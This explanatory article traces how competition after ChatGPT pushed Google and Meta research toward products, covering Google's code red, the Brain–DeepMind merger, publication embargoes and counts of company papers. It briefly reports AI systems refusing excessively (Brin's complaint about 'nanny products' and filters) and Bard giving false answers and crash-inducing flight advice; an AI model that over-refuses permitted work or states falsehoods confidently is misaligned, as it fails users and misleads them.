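# How competition after ChatGPT's launch moved big-tech AI research away from long-horizon work

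## Corporate AI research before ChatGPT

OpenAI, an artificial intelligence (AI) company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It ran on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Over the following four years, Google, Meta and other large developers moved researchers, computing power and management attention towards LLMs and products based on them. Many researchers, including former employees, believe that long-horizon research suffered as a result, though the companies mostly deny it.

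Long-horizon research is work whose scientific or commercial payoff is uncertain and years away when it begins. Large technology companies funded a good deal of it in the 2010s. It is hard to tell whether competition then displaced it, partly because companies were cutting costs, projects were finishing and beliefs about LLMs were changing in the same years, and partly because accounts of the earlier labs tend to make them sound freer and more alike than they were.

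### Why companies paid for open research

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) noted earlier findings that firms were doing less research of their own, but showed that they were doing more in AI. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and took the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest as their turning point. A neural network trained on graphics chips won the contest, which made deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) suddenly popular. Ahmed and Wahed used conferences outside AI, which deep learning had hardly touched, to estimate how many papers firms would have published without it. The largest technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this estimate, compared with their average of 23 across computer science conferences.

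Hiring was one pressing reason for companies to let their researchers publish. Few people knew how to make deep learning work, and many of those who did held university posts. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 faculty members whom large firms hired from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. These academics expected to keep publishing. Yann LeCun, who set up Facebook's AI laboratory, argued in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, that a company will struggle to hire self-respecting scientists if it forbids them to discuss their work.

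LeCun also argued that publication helps in managing research. An idea may take twenty years to pay off commercially, or may never do so, so neither scientists nor managers can rely on product results. In the meantime, papers and citations give scientists a measure of their work and managers an outside opinion on research that the company has trouble judging for itself. LeCun was defending a system he had built, but Google's main deep-learning group also judged its research by publication. In *The Google Brain Team*, Dean (2017) named acceptance at leading conferences as an important measure of the quality of the group's research.

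Publishing also had commercial uses. Drawing on the economics literature, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) note in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that a technical reputation impresses investors and customers as well as recruits, and that publication can stop a competitor from patenting an idea. In *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research*, Spector, Norvig and Petrov (2012) gave the risk of "getting blindsided by new technology developments" as one reason for companies to do research. In this sense a laboratory resembles a financial option, because the company pays a sum each year for the chance to move early if a speculative project succeeds, and writes off the rest.

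The arrangement moved the most expensive experiments out of universities. Besiroglu and colleagues looked at the quarter of 650 notable AI models that used the most compute (computing power, mostly specialised chips) for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By the time ChatGPT appeared, if the companies declined to run a large experiment, often nobody else could run it.

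### Google Brain, DeepMind and FAIR

Google's general practice had always been to steer research towards practical use. Spector and two colleagues at Google described a "hybrid" model in which research should benefit users "within a few years at most". Teams usually wrote product-quality code from the start and broke long projects into short, measurable steps. The company still published its research, and its output rose from 13 papers in 2003 to 279 in 2011. But Spector and colleagues conceded that the model probably favoured incremental research and might fail where progress needed large leaps in very different directions. In *Our unique approach to research* (2012), published ten years before ChatGPT's launch, Google also acknowledged a concern that research would "take a back seat" to shorter-term work.

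Google Brain, the in-house deep-learning group, was a deliberate departure from this. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, co-founded it in 2011, according to Cyprus Mail's *Google AI shake up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role* (2026). Dean (2017) explained in *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research* that researchers "set their own agendas" because the group's problems called for the broadest possible exploration. The group took in more than 50 interns a year, and a third of its 2017 papers had authors from more than one institution. Google added on the group's mission page that researchers could choose how closely to work with products, and that many of their advances might take years to become useful. The page ends with an invitation to apply for a job, so it probably presents the group favorably. It also lists the group's contributions to Search, Translate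 and Photos, which shows that Brain was not isolated from Google's business.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that could match or outdo people at all kinds of intellectual tasks. Google bought the company in January 2014. According to Hodson's 2019 magazine investigation, *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis wanted to combine the drive of a startup, the brains of a great university and the money of a very rich parent. DeepMind concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards when they work and adjusts. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go.

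AlphaGo was long-horizon research, but DeepMind's leadership set its goal. Hassabis had spoken in 1997 of one day writing a program to beat the best human Go player. Exploratory, or blue-sky, research is a narrower category in which researchers choose their own topics, with no product in mind. Google Brain's stated policy was closer to this than DeepMind's flagship projects were.

DeepMind's freedom depended on its parent company's willingness to cover its losses. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, reports that Google's money spared the scientists much worry about revenue. Hodson reports that DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, when it billed other companies in the Google group £54 million for its services. Thomson's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (2020) reports that the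 annual loss had reached £476.6 million by 2019 and that Google waived a £1.1 billion loan. Hodson found that AI researchers were already wondering in private whether the group's finance chief would rein in DeepMind, as had happened to other loss-making subsidiaries.

Facebook founded its laboratory, FAIR (now short for Fundamental AI Research), in December 2013. LeCun modeled it on Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, and described his method as hiring the best people, giving them the means and getting out of their way. Hassabis also cited Bell Labs as an inspiration in the Nobel Prize's interview *Demis Hassabis* (2024). Former FAIR staff support LeCun's account. One told Goldman (2025), in *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say*, that a researcher could pitch a project in robotics, vision or speech to a manager "and just do it". William Falcon, who did part of his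 doctoral research there in 2019, compared working at FAIR to being a professor with far more compute and better pay, and called that time a honeymoon period.

The work reached products, sometimes slowly. In 2018, on FAIR's fifth anniversary, Facebook said the laboratory had spent three years on a new design for machine translation, and that its image-recognition research had contributed to the tool that describes photographs to people with impaired sight. FAIR also gave away PyTorch, a software toolkit for building neural networks, which developers outside the company widely adopted.

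### The transformer and ChatGPT

In June 2017 Google researchers posted *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper on machine translation that introduced a new neural network design called the transformer. Language networks at the time usually processed a sentence one word after another. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another, a step called self-attention, and during training it can do this for the whole passage at once. This suits chips that perform many calculations in parallel, so it became practical to train much larger models on much more text. Other researchers took up the design immediately. LeCun recalls that the paper had about 700 citations before it was presented at a conference.

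OpenAI built its GPT models, and then ChatGPT, on Google's transformer. This has become the standard example of a company giving away an idea that a rival used against it, but it is a weaker argument for secrecy than it sounds. The transformer paper itself drew on earlier work on attention, which LeCun traces to Yoshua Bengio's university laboratory in Montreal. Google also profited from the transformer, using it for BERT, a language model that helped answer search queries years before ChatGPT, but it had not released a transformer-based chatbot to the public.

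Google announced LaMDA, a model that could hold a conversation, in 2021, and by late 2022 it had let a group of novelists and other writers try a writing tool based on the model. Meta and Amazon also had their own large language models. In November 2022, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, said in an interview that it would not be responsible to let people generate text in bulk without controls (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). Four weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, free to anyone with an internet connection. Users could type a question or request in ordinary language and get a fluent reply, which was often useful and sometimes false. Millions of people tried it within about two months.

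Google and Meta were therefore alarmed mainly because OpenAI had shown that the public wanted a product they could have offered but had held back, rather than because they had missed a scientific discovery. Microsoft, Google's rival in search, was also putting billions of dollars into OpenAI. Google had the most to lose because it depends largely on search advertising. Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told O'Brien that ChatGPT's answers were too inaccurate, outdated and expensive to produce to seriously threaten Google's search business, but Google's management had by then declared an emergency.

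### What counts as a change of horizon

CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products*, from May 2025, covers the decline of FAIR, stricter vetting of research papers at Google DeepMind and shorter safety tests at OpenAI. Like much of the reporting on the subject, it does not distinguish between four changes that can happen separately.

A company does less exploratory work when its researchers are no longer free to choose topics without a product in view. It publishes less when it keeps results to itself, though it may continue the same research. It can reduce safety work by doing less research into making AI systems reliable, controllable and harmless, or by testing a particular model for less time before release, and it may do either without the other. Closer ties to products do not necessarily make research more short-term. The transformer came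 out of work on translation, a service that Google already ran.

Counting papers cannot show whether companies are doing less safety research or only publishing less of it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that companies leave some of their safety research unpublished, and that the share probably varies by topic. Studies of how a model works internally are fairly harmless to publish, but some studies of how to defend a model could help an attacker.

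Outsiders seldom see a research budget, so they go by five signs. Each of them has a weakness, and most turned up before ChatGPT.

- Staff move from research groups to product groups. This is direct evidence, since people who spend their days on a product are not doing something else. But Spector and colleagues described moving people between projects as ordinary Google policy in 2012, and a researcher may also ask for the transfer.
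- Compute moves. For work that needs large models this may be the best sign of all, and it is the hardest to check, because companies keep the figures secret. A team's share can also shrink while the amount it receives grows.
- Projects close. A closure is easy to date, but projects also end because they have succeeded or failed. Spector and colleagues mention Google Health as a long-term effort that the company was willing to rethink when it seemed not to be succeeding. It matters more whether anything equally speculative takes the old project's place.
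- Approval rules tighten. These bear on publication first, and on the research only indirectly. Hodson found DeepMind researchers complaining in 2019 of layers of internal approval, which DeepMind thought necessary to avoid frightening the public about AGI.
- Reporting lines change. Reorganisations are public, and therefore easy to read too much into, since a new superior may leave the daily work untouched. Meta put FAIR under Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, in 2022, and many researchers left. ChatGPT cannot explain that, because it did not yet exist.

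### Staff accounts and company statements

The main sources on what happened inside the companies are current and former employees, many of them unnamed. CNBC spoke to more than a dozen AI professionals, and Goldman spoke to seven former Meta employees. Hodson had 25 sources, most of them anonymous. Sources usually withheld their names because they weren't authorized to talk to reporters, which is no reason to doubt their honesty, but readers cannot tell what job a source held or whether the same person spoke to two reporters. Goldman and CNBC wrote about FAIR within weeks of each other, so their reports may not be fully independent even where they agree.

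People who left are also unrepresentative, since those who liked the new direction had more reason to stay. But not all of them complain. Erik Meijer, whose team Meta laid off in 2022, told Goldman it would be great if FAIR disappeared and that companies wanting fundamental research should give the money to universities.

One of Goldman's sources left FAIR in 2021. He can describe first-hand how freely people there chose their projects before then, but his knowledge of the lab after ChatGPT's launch is presumably second-hand.

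Companies have figures that their former employees lack, but they also have an obvious interest in reassuring recruits and investors, and their replies tend to be about intentions. Meta told both Goldman and CNBC that its commitment to FAIR remained strong, which could be true under almost any division of staff and chips. It would neither confirm nor deny that FAIR received less compute than the product teams, saying it does not comment on such matters. Declining to comment is not an admission, but when several people make a specific claim and the company answers only in general terms, the claim deserves provisional belief. It would deserve less if a named person in a position to know denied it in detail. Admissions against a company's own interest are the most valuable statements, and they are rare. The remarks on incremental research by Spector and colleagues are one example.

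Several former employees told CNBC that Meta had directed FAIR researchers to work more closely with product teams as part of its cost cutting, during layoffs that began in late 2022 and eliminated 21,000 jobs. They may well be right about the instruction, but they may only be guessing how much it was meant to cut costs and how much it was a response to ChatGPT.

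## Google: the code red and the merger of Brain and DeepMind

### The code red

About three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Grant and Metz of the New York Times reported, based on a memo and an audio recording, that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had "upended" the work of numerous groups to respond to it. Google's management had declared a "code red". The company reassigned teams in research, Trust and Safety (the department that deals with abuse and harmful content) and elsewhere to help develop and release new AI prototypes and products. The reassignments were to last until a major conference in May. Google also told employees to build tools for generating images, like OpenAI's DALL-E, which more than three million people had used.

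This is direct evidence of a shorter horizon, because people from a research division had about five months to help produce something the public could use. But Grant and Metz do not say how many people moved or what work they left.

The alarm was mainly about advertising, which had brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue the year before. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee whose startup was building similar technology, pointed out that a user who gets a perfect answer won't click on any ads. One Google executive said the company's future depended on the effort.

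By the start of February 2023, Google had asked one AI team to prioritize a response to ChatGPT over its other work, according to a memo cited by Fortune (2023). Lily Lin, a Google spokesperson, would not confirm that a public chatbot was coming. She said Google was still testing its technology internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also came back to help. They had spent little time at the company since giving up their daily roles in 2019. At Pichai's invitation, they met executives several times in December 2022, reviewed the AI product strategy, approved plans and suggested ways to add more chatbot features to search. Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023 and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features, according to Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (2023), which quotes a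 New York Times report at length. Google also set up a fast-track review, the "Green Lane", which pushed employees responsible for checking that technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products faster.

### Layoffs and the end of Everyday Robots

On 20 January 2023, while Google was planning these products, its parent company Alphabet announced it would lay off about 12,000 people, or 6% of its workforce. The best-known research group lost in the cuts was Everyday Robots, an Alphabet subsidiary that had trained more than a hundred one-armed, wheeled robots to do chores such as wiping cafeteria tables, sorting rubbish and opening doors. It had left X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative ventures, just over a year earlier.

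Wessling (2023), in *Alphabet closes Everyday Robots among layoffs*, describes Everyday Robots as one of the few projects that Alphabet disbanded as part of its budget cuts. Morris (2023), in *Alphabet's layoffs include robots that cleaned its cafeteria*, also attributes the closure to cost-cutting. Neither attributes it to competition with OpenAI. Alphabet moved some of the technology and part of the team into existing robotics projects at Google Research, its general research division.

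In August 2022 Everyday Robots was itself using LLMs to help its machines work out what people wanted when they asked for something, according to EMARKETER's *Alphabet-subsidiary Everyday Robots powers down amid zealous budget cuts*, so its closure was not simply a case of language models pushing out robotics. EMARKETER also reports a 20% staff cut at Intrinsic, Alphabet's industrial robotics company, and attributes both to cost cutting.

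Competition may still have influenced which projects Alphabet chose to cut. A company that has to save money and launch 20 AI products in the same year will probably cut work that doesn't contribute to them, and household robots were years from paying for themselves. But this is an inference from the timing, and the reported reason for both cuts is the budget.

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Insurance Journal's reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the January layoffs also took at least three people from the team working on responsible AI, including its head of governance and programs. Current and former employees said the race with OpenAI had weakened the position of those who remained.

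### The launch of Bard

Google began promoting Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former workers and read internal documents about the launch. It reported that one employee who tested Bard beforehand called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. In February an employee posted a message asking the company not to launch Bard because it was "worse than useless". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many of them agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

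Before releasing a product, Google scores its readiness in several categories. In December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the responsible innovation group that it might have to compromise to speed up releases. Products would still need to score 100% on child safety, but on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, 80 or 85% might be enough. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in March she overruled members of her team who had judged Bard not ready because it could cause harm.

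Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with disclaimers and stronger safeguards. The two accounts differ over who made the decision, but Gennai did not dispute in her statement that her reviewers had found Bard unready. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams concerned.

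Bard is good evidence that Google became willing to release products with known faults, but weaker evidence about its research. The company had worked on chatbots for several years, and in those months it mostly hurried the step from a working model to a public product.

Some staff welcomed the change. A former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, Google's engineers could struggle to get access to the company's most advanced models and often started by experimenting with other companies' models. Others inside Google thought the company should release new technology to the public as early as possible because feedback would improve it faster, and some considered Bard safer than competing chatbots. Gaurav Nemade, who worked on Google's chatbots as a product manager until 2020, saw "some positive changes" in the code red.

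Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff at a quarterly meeting that research would turn towards products, with new limits on publishing papers. Employees watching the live stream responded with upbeat emoji, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. One attendee said that "OpenAI was beating us at our own game". The emoji are weak evidence of staff opinion, since people who disliked the announcement may not have wanted to show it in front of their managers. Still, the reaction suggests that at least some of Google's researchers wanted to compete. Bloomberg's reporters, however, found workers who were demoralised by the rush.

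### The merger of April 2023

On 20 April 2023 Pichai announced that Google Brain and DeepMind would merge into a single unit, Google DeepMind, with Demis Hassabis as its chief executive. Alphabet had already said in February that it would stop reporting DeepMind under "Other Bets", the category for investments with less immediate impact, and count it in corporate costs, because other parts of the company were now using DeepMind's technology. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) notes that colleagues had typically seen DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in Google's products.

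Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai. In *Google DeepMind*, the published staff announcement from Pichai and Hassabis, Pichai called this an "elevated role" and said Dean would head the most important technical projects, beginning with a series of powerful models that could handle several kinds of data. Those models became Gemini. Two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. These descriptions can both be true, since Dean kept a strong say in the science while Hassabis gained authority over the Brain researchers.

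Brain's stated policy had given researchers more say over their topics than DeepMind's flagship projects did. In his message to staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) wrote that the merged unit had to work faster and simplify how it made decisions. He set up a Scientific Board under Koray Kavukcuoglu, a longtime DeepMind researcher, to oversee the progress and direction of research, and added Eli Collins, a vice president of product, to his leadership team. He acknowledged that people would have many questions about what the merger meant for them and their teams, and promised answers as quickly as possible.

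Pichai gave speed and focus as his reasons for the merger. He wrote that AI was progressing faster than ever, and that a single team backed by Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate" the company's work. He also said the new unit would help Google build more capable systems more safely and responsibly. He didn't mention OpenAI or ChatGPT, though Alba and Love presented the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind.

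Google's scientists have since named compute as a more specific reason for the merger. Training a large model occupies many chips for weeks or months, and models have tended to improve with more training compute. If two groups divide the chips, each may build a weaker model than they could have built together. Dean told Fortune (2024) that the merger let Google "pool the compute" for one large effort instead of several fragmented ones. In an interview described in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Hassabis said that even Google did not have enough compute for two "frontier projects", meaning attempts to build the most capable models of the day.

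Dean gave more of the history in a 2026 conversation in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Before Gemini, he helped steer Google's language models PaLM and PaLM 2, while Oriol Vinyals led work on general-purpose models at DeepMind. Dean wrote a half-page memo arguing that it was silly to split the best ideas and the chips between teams that weren't really collaborating. Vinyals recalled that the Gemini project began in early 2023.

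These recollections come from people whose project succeeded, and they may make the decision look tidier than it was. But the explanation stayed the same between 2024 and 2026, and it is technically sensible. Even without ChatGPT, anyone who believed that one very large model could do the work of many smaller ones had a reason to combine the teams. Competition best explains the timing, because Google had owned both groups since 2014 and merged them less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. Hassabis described 2023 as a wake-up call.

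According to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory's leadership from Hassabis in 2026. In the conversation with Dean, he said that AI research used to be "much more academic" and that ten years earlier exploration had mattered more than how a team was organised. He argued that projects on the scale of Gemini needed many researchers working together in a focused operation instead of building things in parallel. He was defending the change, so his account is stronger evidence of it than a similar remark from someone who had left in anger. It applies to the people building large models, but not necessarily to everyone in the laboratory.

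Google Research continued as a separate division under James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society. Pichai said its fields included quantum computing, health, climate, privacy, responsible AI and the theory of algorithms. Several of these, such as quantum computing, are long-horizon subjects. QR Code Press' *Sundar Pichai has announced that the AI model development teams will be* (2024) reports that in 2024 Pichai moved more teams that built AI models from Google Research into Google DeepMind. He said that the first merger had helped speed up Gemini. Google Research kept a broad range of basic science but lost much of its part in developing large AI models, the field in which it had invented the transformer.

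### Brin's memo

By 2023 Brin was back in the office three or four times a week, working with researchers, holding weekly discussions of new AI research and reportedly taking part in some hiring decisions, according to Fortune (2025). In a February 2025 memo to the staff who worked on Gemini, he wrote, "Competition has accelerated immensely and the final race to AGI is afoot." He thought Google had everything it needed to win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts.

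In the memo, Brin recommended coming to the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity". He warned that working longer could lead to burnout, but also criticised colleagues who did "the bare minimum", saying they demoralised everyone else. The memo did not change Google's official policy, which required three days a week in the office (Ma, 2025, *Sergey Brin told Google's AI staff that working 60 hours a week*).

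Brin also wanted the Gemini team to use Google's own AI more for writing code, because he expected AI that improves itself to lead to AGI, according to Li's *Sergey Brin says 'final race to A.G.I. is afoot'* (2025). He asked staff to stop "building nanny products" and to trust users more, because filters and refusals had overrun Google's AI, according to PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks* (2025). Pichai had already told employees late in 2024 that 2025 would be critical and that the company needed to move faster.

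The memo complicates the claim that Google gave up long-horizon work, because AGI is about as ambitious a research goal as a company can have. Hassabis recalled in his merger message that when DeepMind began pursuing AGI in 2010, many people thought it was decades away. Brin kept the goal and treated it as close. If he was right, Gemini was the most direct route to the laboratory's original aim. But believing that the race is in its last stage makes it harder to justify committing chips and people to an idea that might take ten years to work. Brin addressed only the Gemini staff and did not ask anyone to drop other research.

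### Other research and Gemini's recovery

Google DeepMind continued to publish scientific work that had little to do with chatbots. In January 2024 it presented AlphaGeometry, a program that solved olympiad geometry problems, and in May it announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. Hassabis also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a version of AlphaFold that the laboratory had built before ChatGPT, so the prize is weak evidence of conditions after the merger. The newer projects are better evidence, although they too may have drawn on teams and ideas from the earlier period.

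The commercial results took longer. Google had some embarrassing failures, including a Gemini image generator that depicted Nazis as racially diverse and a search feature that suggested eating rocks. Big Technology, a newsletter, reports that Google made fewer such mistakes in 2025 despite moving faster. People inside the company credited Pichai, who had called the image episode "completely unacceptable" in a memo and made organisational changes.

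By late 2025 Google was competitive again. It released Gemini 3 and a popular image generator nicknamed Nano Banana, and Lichtenberg credits the two with a rise of about 65% in Alphabet's share price by the end of the year. Fortune (2025) reported in November that the company had added nearly $1 trillion in market value since mid-October. Search revenue also rose 15% in the third quarter to $56.56 billion, according to Big Technology, although ChatGPT had by then reached 800 million users.

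In December, Axios' *Google creates "code red" scramble for its AI rivals* (2025) described Google's competitors as nervous and defensive, and OpenAI declared its own code red. But Google's lead was not secure. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that a model due the following week beat Gemini 3 in internal tests.

Pichai had promised that the merger would speed up Google's AI work, and Gemini 3 is strong evidence that the company achieved what it wanted commercially. The financial figures are less useful for judging the merger, because investors were also responding to demand for Google's AI chips and to Warren Buffett's purchase of a $4.9 billion stake, and search benefited from advertising systems that Google had spent decades building.

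Speaking at Stanford University in December 2025, Brin traced Google's position to years of earlier research, chip development and data centres, Fortune reports. He also said that Google had "messed up" by underinvesting in AI, according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*. The reorganised company could build Gemini quickly partly because it already had the transformer, its own chips and two large groups of experienced researchers. Its success therefore doesn't show that Google could have done without the older, slower work, or that it is now doing enough of that work to supply its next products.

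Hassabis told Lichtenberg's colleague Alyson Shontell that Google had recovered the "shipping culture" of 10 to 15 years earlier, when it took calculated risks and released products quickly. Around that time, Spector and his colleagues at Google wrote that the company's research should benefit users within a few years. Google also founded Brain and bought DeepMind in that period, and gave both of them longer than that. It has since ended this exception, at least for the people who build Gemini.

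## Google's limits on publishing, and counts of company papers

### The product rule of 2023

Google became more secretive about its research in the same months that it reorganised its researchers. In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, Jeff Dean told researchers that the company would share their papers only after turning the work into products. The Washington Post reported the change in May. Google made the change partly out of concern that its own papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Google also introduced new evaluation metrics to turn papers into products faster.

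The rule was a way to secure a head start. If Google had followed the rule in 2017, it might have held back the transformer paper until it used the design in its search engine, about two years later. OpenAI would then probably have started work on its GPT models later.

Taken literally, the rule would delay long-horizon research the most, because a finding with no product in sight would have to wait indefinitely. Google can't have been that strict with everyone, because Google DeepMind went on to publish work such as AlphaGeometry, which had no obvious product. Fox Business describes a milder version, in which Google would take the opportunity to use a finding in its products before publishing it.

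### The embargo of 2025

Two years later Google DeepMind tightened its own rules, the Financial Times reported in April 2025. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy made it harder to publish and that the company wanted to protect its edge in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

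Researchers now needed several approvals before publishing, according to the summary of the report in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). DeepMind also placed a six-month publication embargo on generative-AI papers it considered strategically sensitive, Nolan (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers blocked other papers altogether, including some with sensitive information about Gemini.

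Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the scientists also said DeepMind held back work in which Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, including a disputed paper on a vulnerability in ChatGPT. A company has an obvious reason to hide its own poor results, but publishing a rival's flaw would seem to help Google. One innocent explanation is that security researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before describing it in public, which would justify a delay but not a permanent block. DeepMind may also have wanted to avoid an exchange of hostile papers with OpenAI.

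DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to the wider research community. This doesn't contradict the claim of an embargo. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that commercial pressure meant some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore". He called this a shame but understandable. He was speaking about the industry in general, but his remark makes the scientists' account more credible because, as head of DeepMind, he had little to gain from saying it.

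In 2019 DeepMind said its internal approvals were needed to avoid alarming the public about AGI, but by 2025 the reported reason was competition. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that a current researcher told the Financial Times they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now, and that a former colleague said it had come to care more about products and less about publishing results "for the general public good".

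Employment contracts may also affect what outsiders learn about these rules. In November 2026, Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported growing frustration among DeepMind staff in London over legally binding limits on what they may say. Walker (2026), in *Google DeepMind faces protest over contracts that ban criticism for life*, reported that the contracts restrict criticism of the company for life. Google says that it doesn't enforce this against people who have left and now gives new staff different contracts, but researchers want it to change the old agreements too. The dispute is about public criticism rather than papers, but the contracts give people who know how DeepMind reviews papers a reason to withhold their names or say nothing.

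### How the rules affect the choice of project

Albergotti noted in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* (2024) that many academics had joined technology companies on the promise that they could keep publishing. Papers matter to these researchers because other employers can read them. A scientist who improves Gemini without publishing may impress managers at Google but has less to show a university or another laboratory.

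Suppose a Google DeepMind researcher can spend the next year improving either language-model training or weather forecasting, and expects equally good papers from both. She can publish the weather paper when she finishes it, but the language-model paper has to pass several reviews and then wait six months, while other laboratories work on the same problem. If she estimates a 70% chance of approval and a 70% chance that nobody else publishes the idea first, her chance of a paper that is both published and new is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two moderate risks can halve what a researcher expects to gain from a project.

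The wait can also be longer than six months, because each of the leading AI conferences takes submissions once a year. If an embargo runs past a deadline, the researcher may have to wait for the next suitable conference, and by then the result may no longer look new.

She might therefore choose the weather, in which case the embargo would favour exploratory research, because it mainly affects work close to Gemini. But she might also choose the language model and stop caring about the paper, since Google can reward her with pay, promotion and chips. Her later projects would then depend more on what Gemini needs than on what interests other scientists. Choosing the weather is probably more attractive to someone early in their career, who needs a public record, than to a well-known researcher whom competitors would hire anyway.

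Hiring figures offer a little support for both possibilities. Nolan reports that Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff using public information, found that DeepMind had recently gained ground in robotics and machine learning for science but lost it in language models. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to research-minded staff. However, competitors were offering language-model specialists extraordinary sums, and DeepMind was deliberately expanding in some of the fields where it gained.

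The reluctance to publish unflattering results also affects which experiments researchers run. A researcher who suspects that Gemini is worse than a competitor's model at some task can expect trouble publishing the comparison, and so has less reason to run it. If several companies behave this way, readers will mostly see the comparisons that each company's own model wins, and will find it hard to notice the ones that were never run.

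The incentive to publish also distorted the choice of projects before 2023. According to an Advisor Perspectives (2023) column on the researchers Google lost, Google Brain lacked a clear strategic direction, which left many of its scientists to obsess over their careers and their visibility on papers. Researchers who want to publish steadily will tend to avoid projects that may produce nothing for five years. Weakening that incentive could help long-horizon work, but only if managers are willing to fund a project for five years without a paper or a product.

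### Counts of company papers

If Google's rules had a large effect, it should have published fewer papers after 2023, or at least increased its output more slowly than others did. Comparing the yearly number of papers from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI before and after ChatGPT's launch would test this, but the main public rankings combine several years into one count.

Poleg's *Companies Publishing the Most AI Research* ranks companies by the number of AI articles carrying their name in the five years to 2025. Alphabet and Microsoft come first, and several Chinese companies are catching up quickly. Two of the five years were almost entirely before ChatGPT's launch, so a decline at the end of the period could easily go unnoticed in the total.

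A tracker run by ETO, a Georgetown University group, has the same problem. In December 2024 its *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* listed 11,213 AI publications for Alphabet, 10,706 for Microsoft and 7,978 for IBM. Meta was not among the first six companies, and the sixth, Alibaba, had 4,316. ETO archived the underlying data in May 2026 and will not update it, according to its *Documentation*.

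OpenAI has published far fewer papers. Fox Business found that in 2023 its website listed 161 research papers going back to 2016. Yet OpenAI had just alarmed Google, so the number of papers is a poor guide to the strength of a company's research.

Other studies give yearly figures, but for companies as a group. In the largest, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, and recorded whether at least one author worked in industry. The share of experimental papers with such an author rose over the decade as a whole but fell noticeably after a peak between 2018 and 2021.

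Companies' share of papers can fall while their number of papers rises, if the total grows fast enough. The five conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. For example, if companies contribute 30 of 100 papers in one year and 50 of 200 in a later one, their share drops from 30% to 25% while their output grows by two thirds. Coakley and colleagues also write that the number of industry papers declined, but the chart they cite shows percentages rather than counts.

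Company papers at these conferences peaked before ChatGPT's release, which makes it harder to attribute the decline to ChatGPT. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds a similar early decline in papers funded by large technology companies, from 11% of all papers at top AI conferences in 2020 to 9% in 2022.

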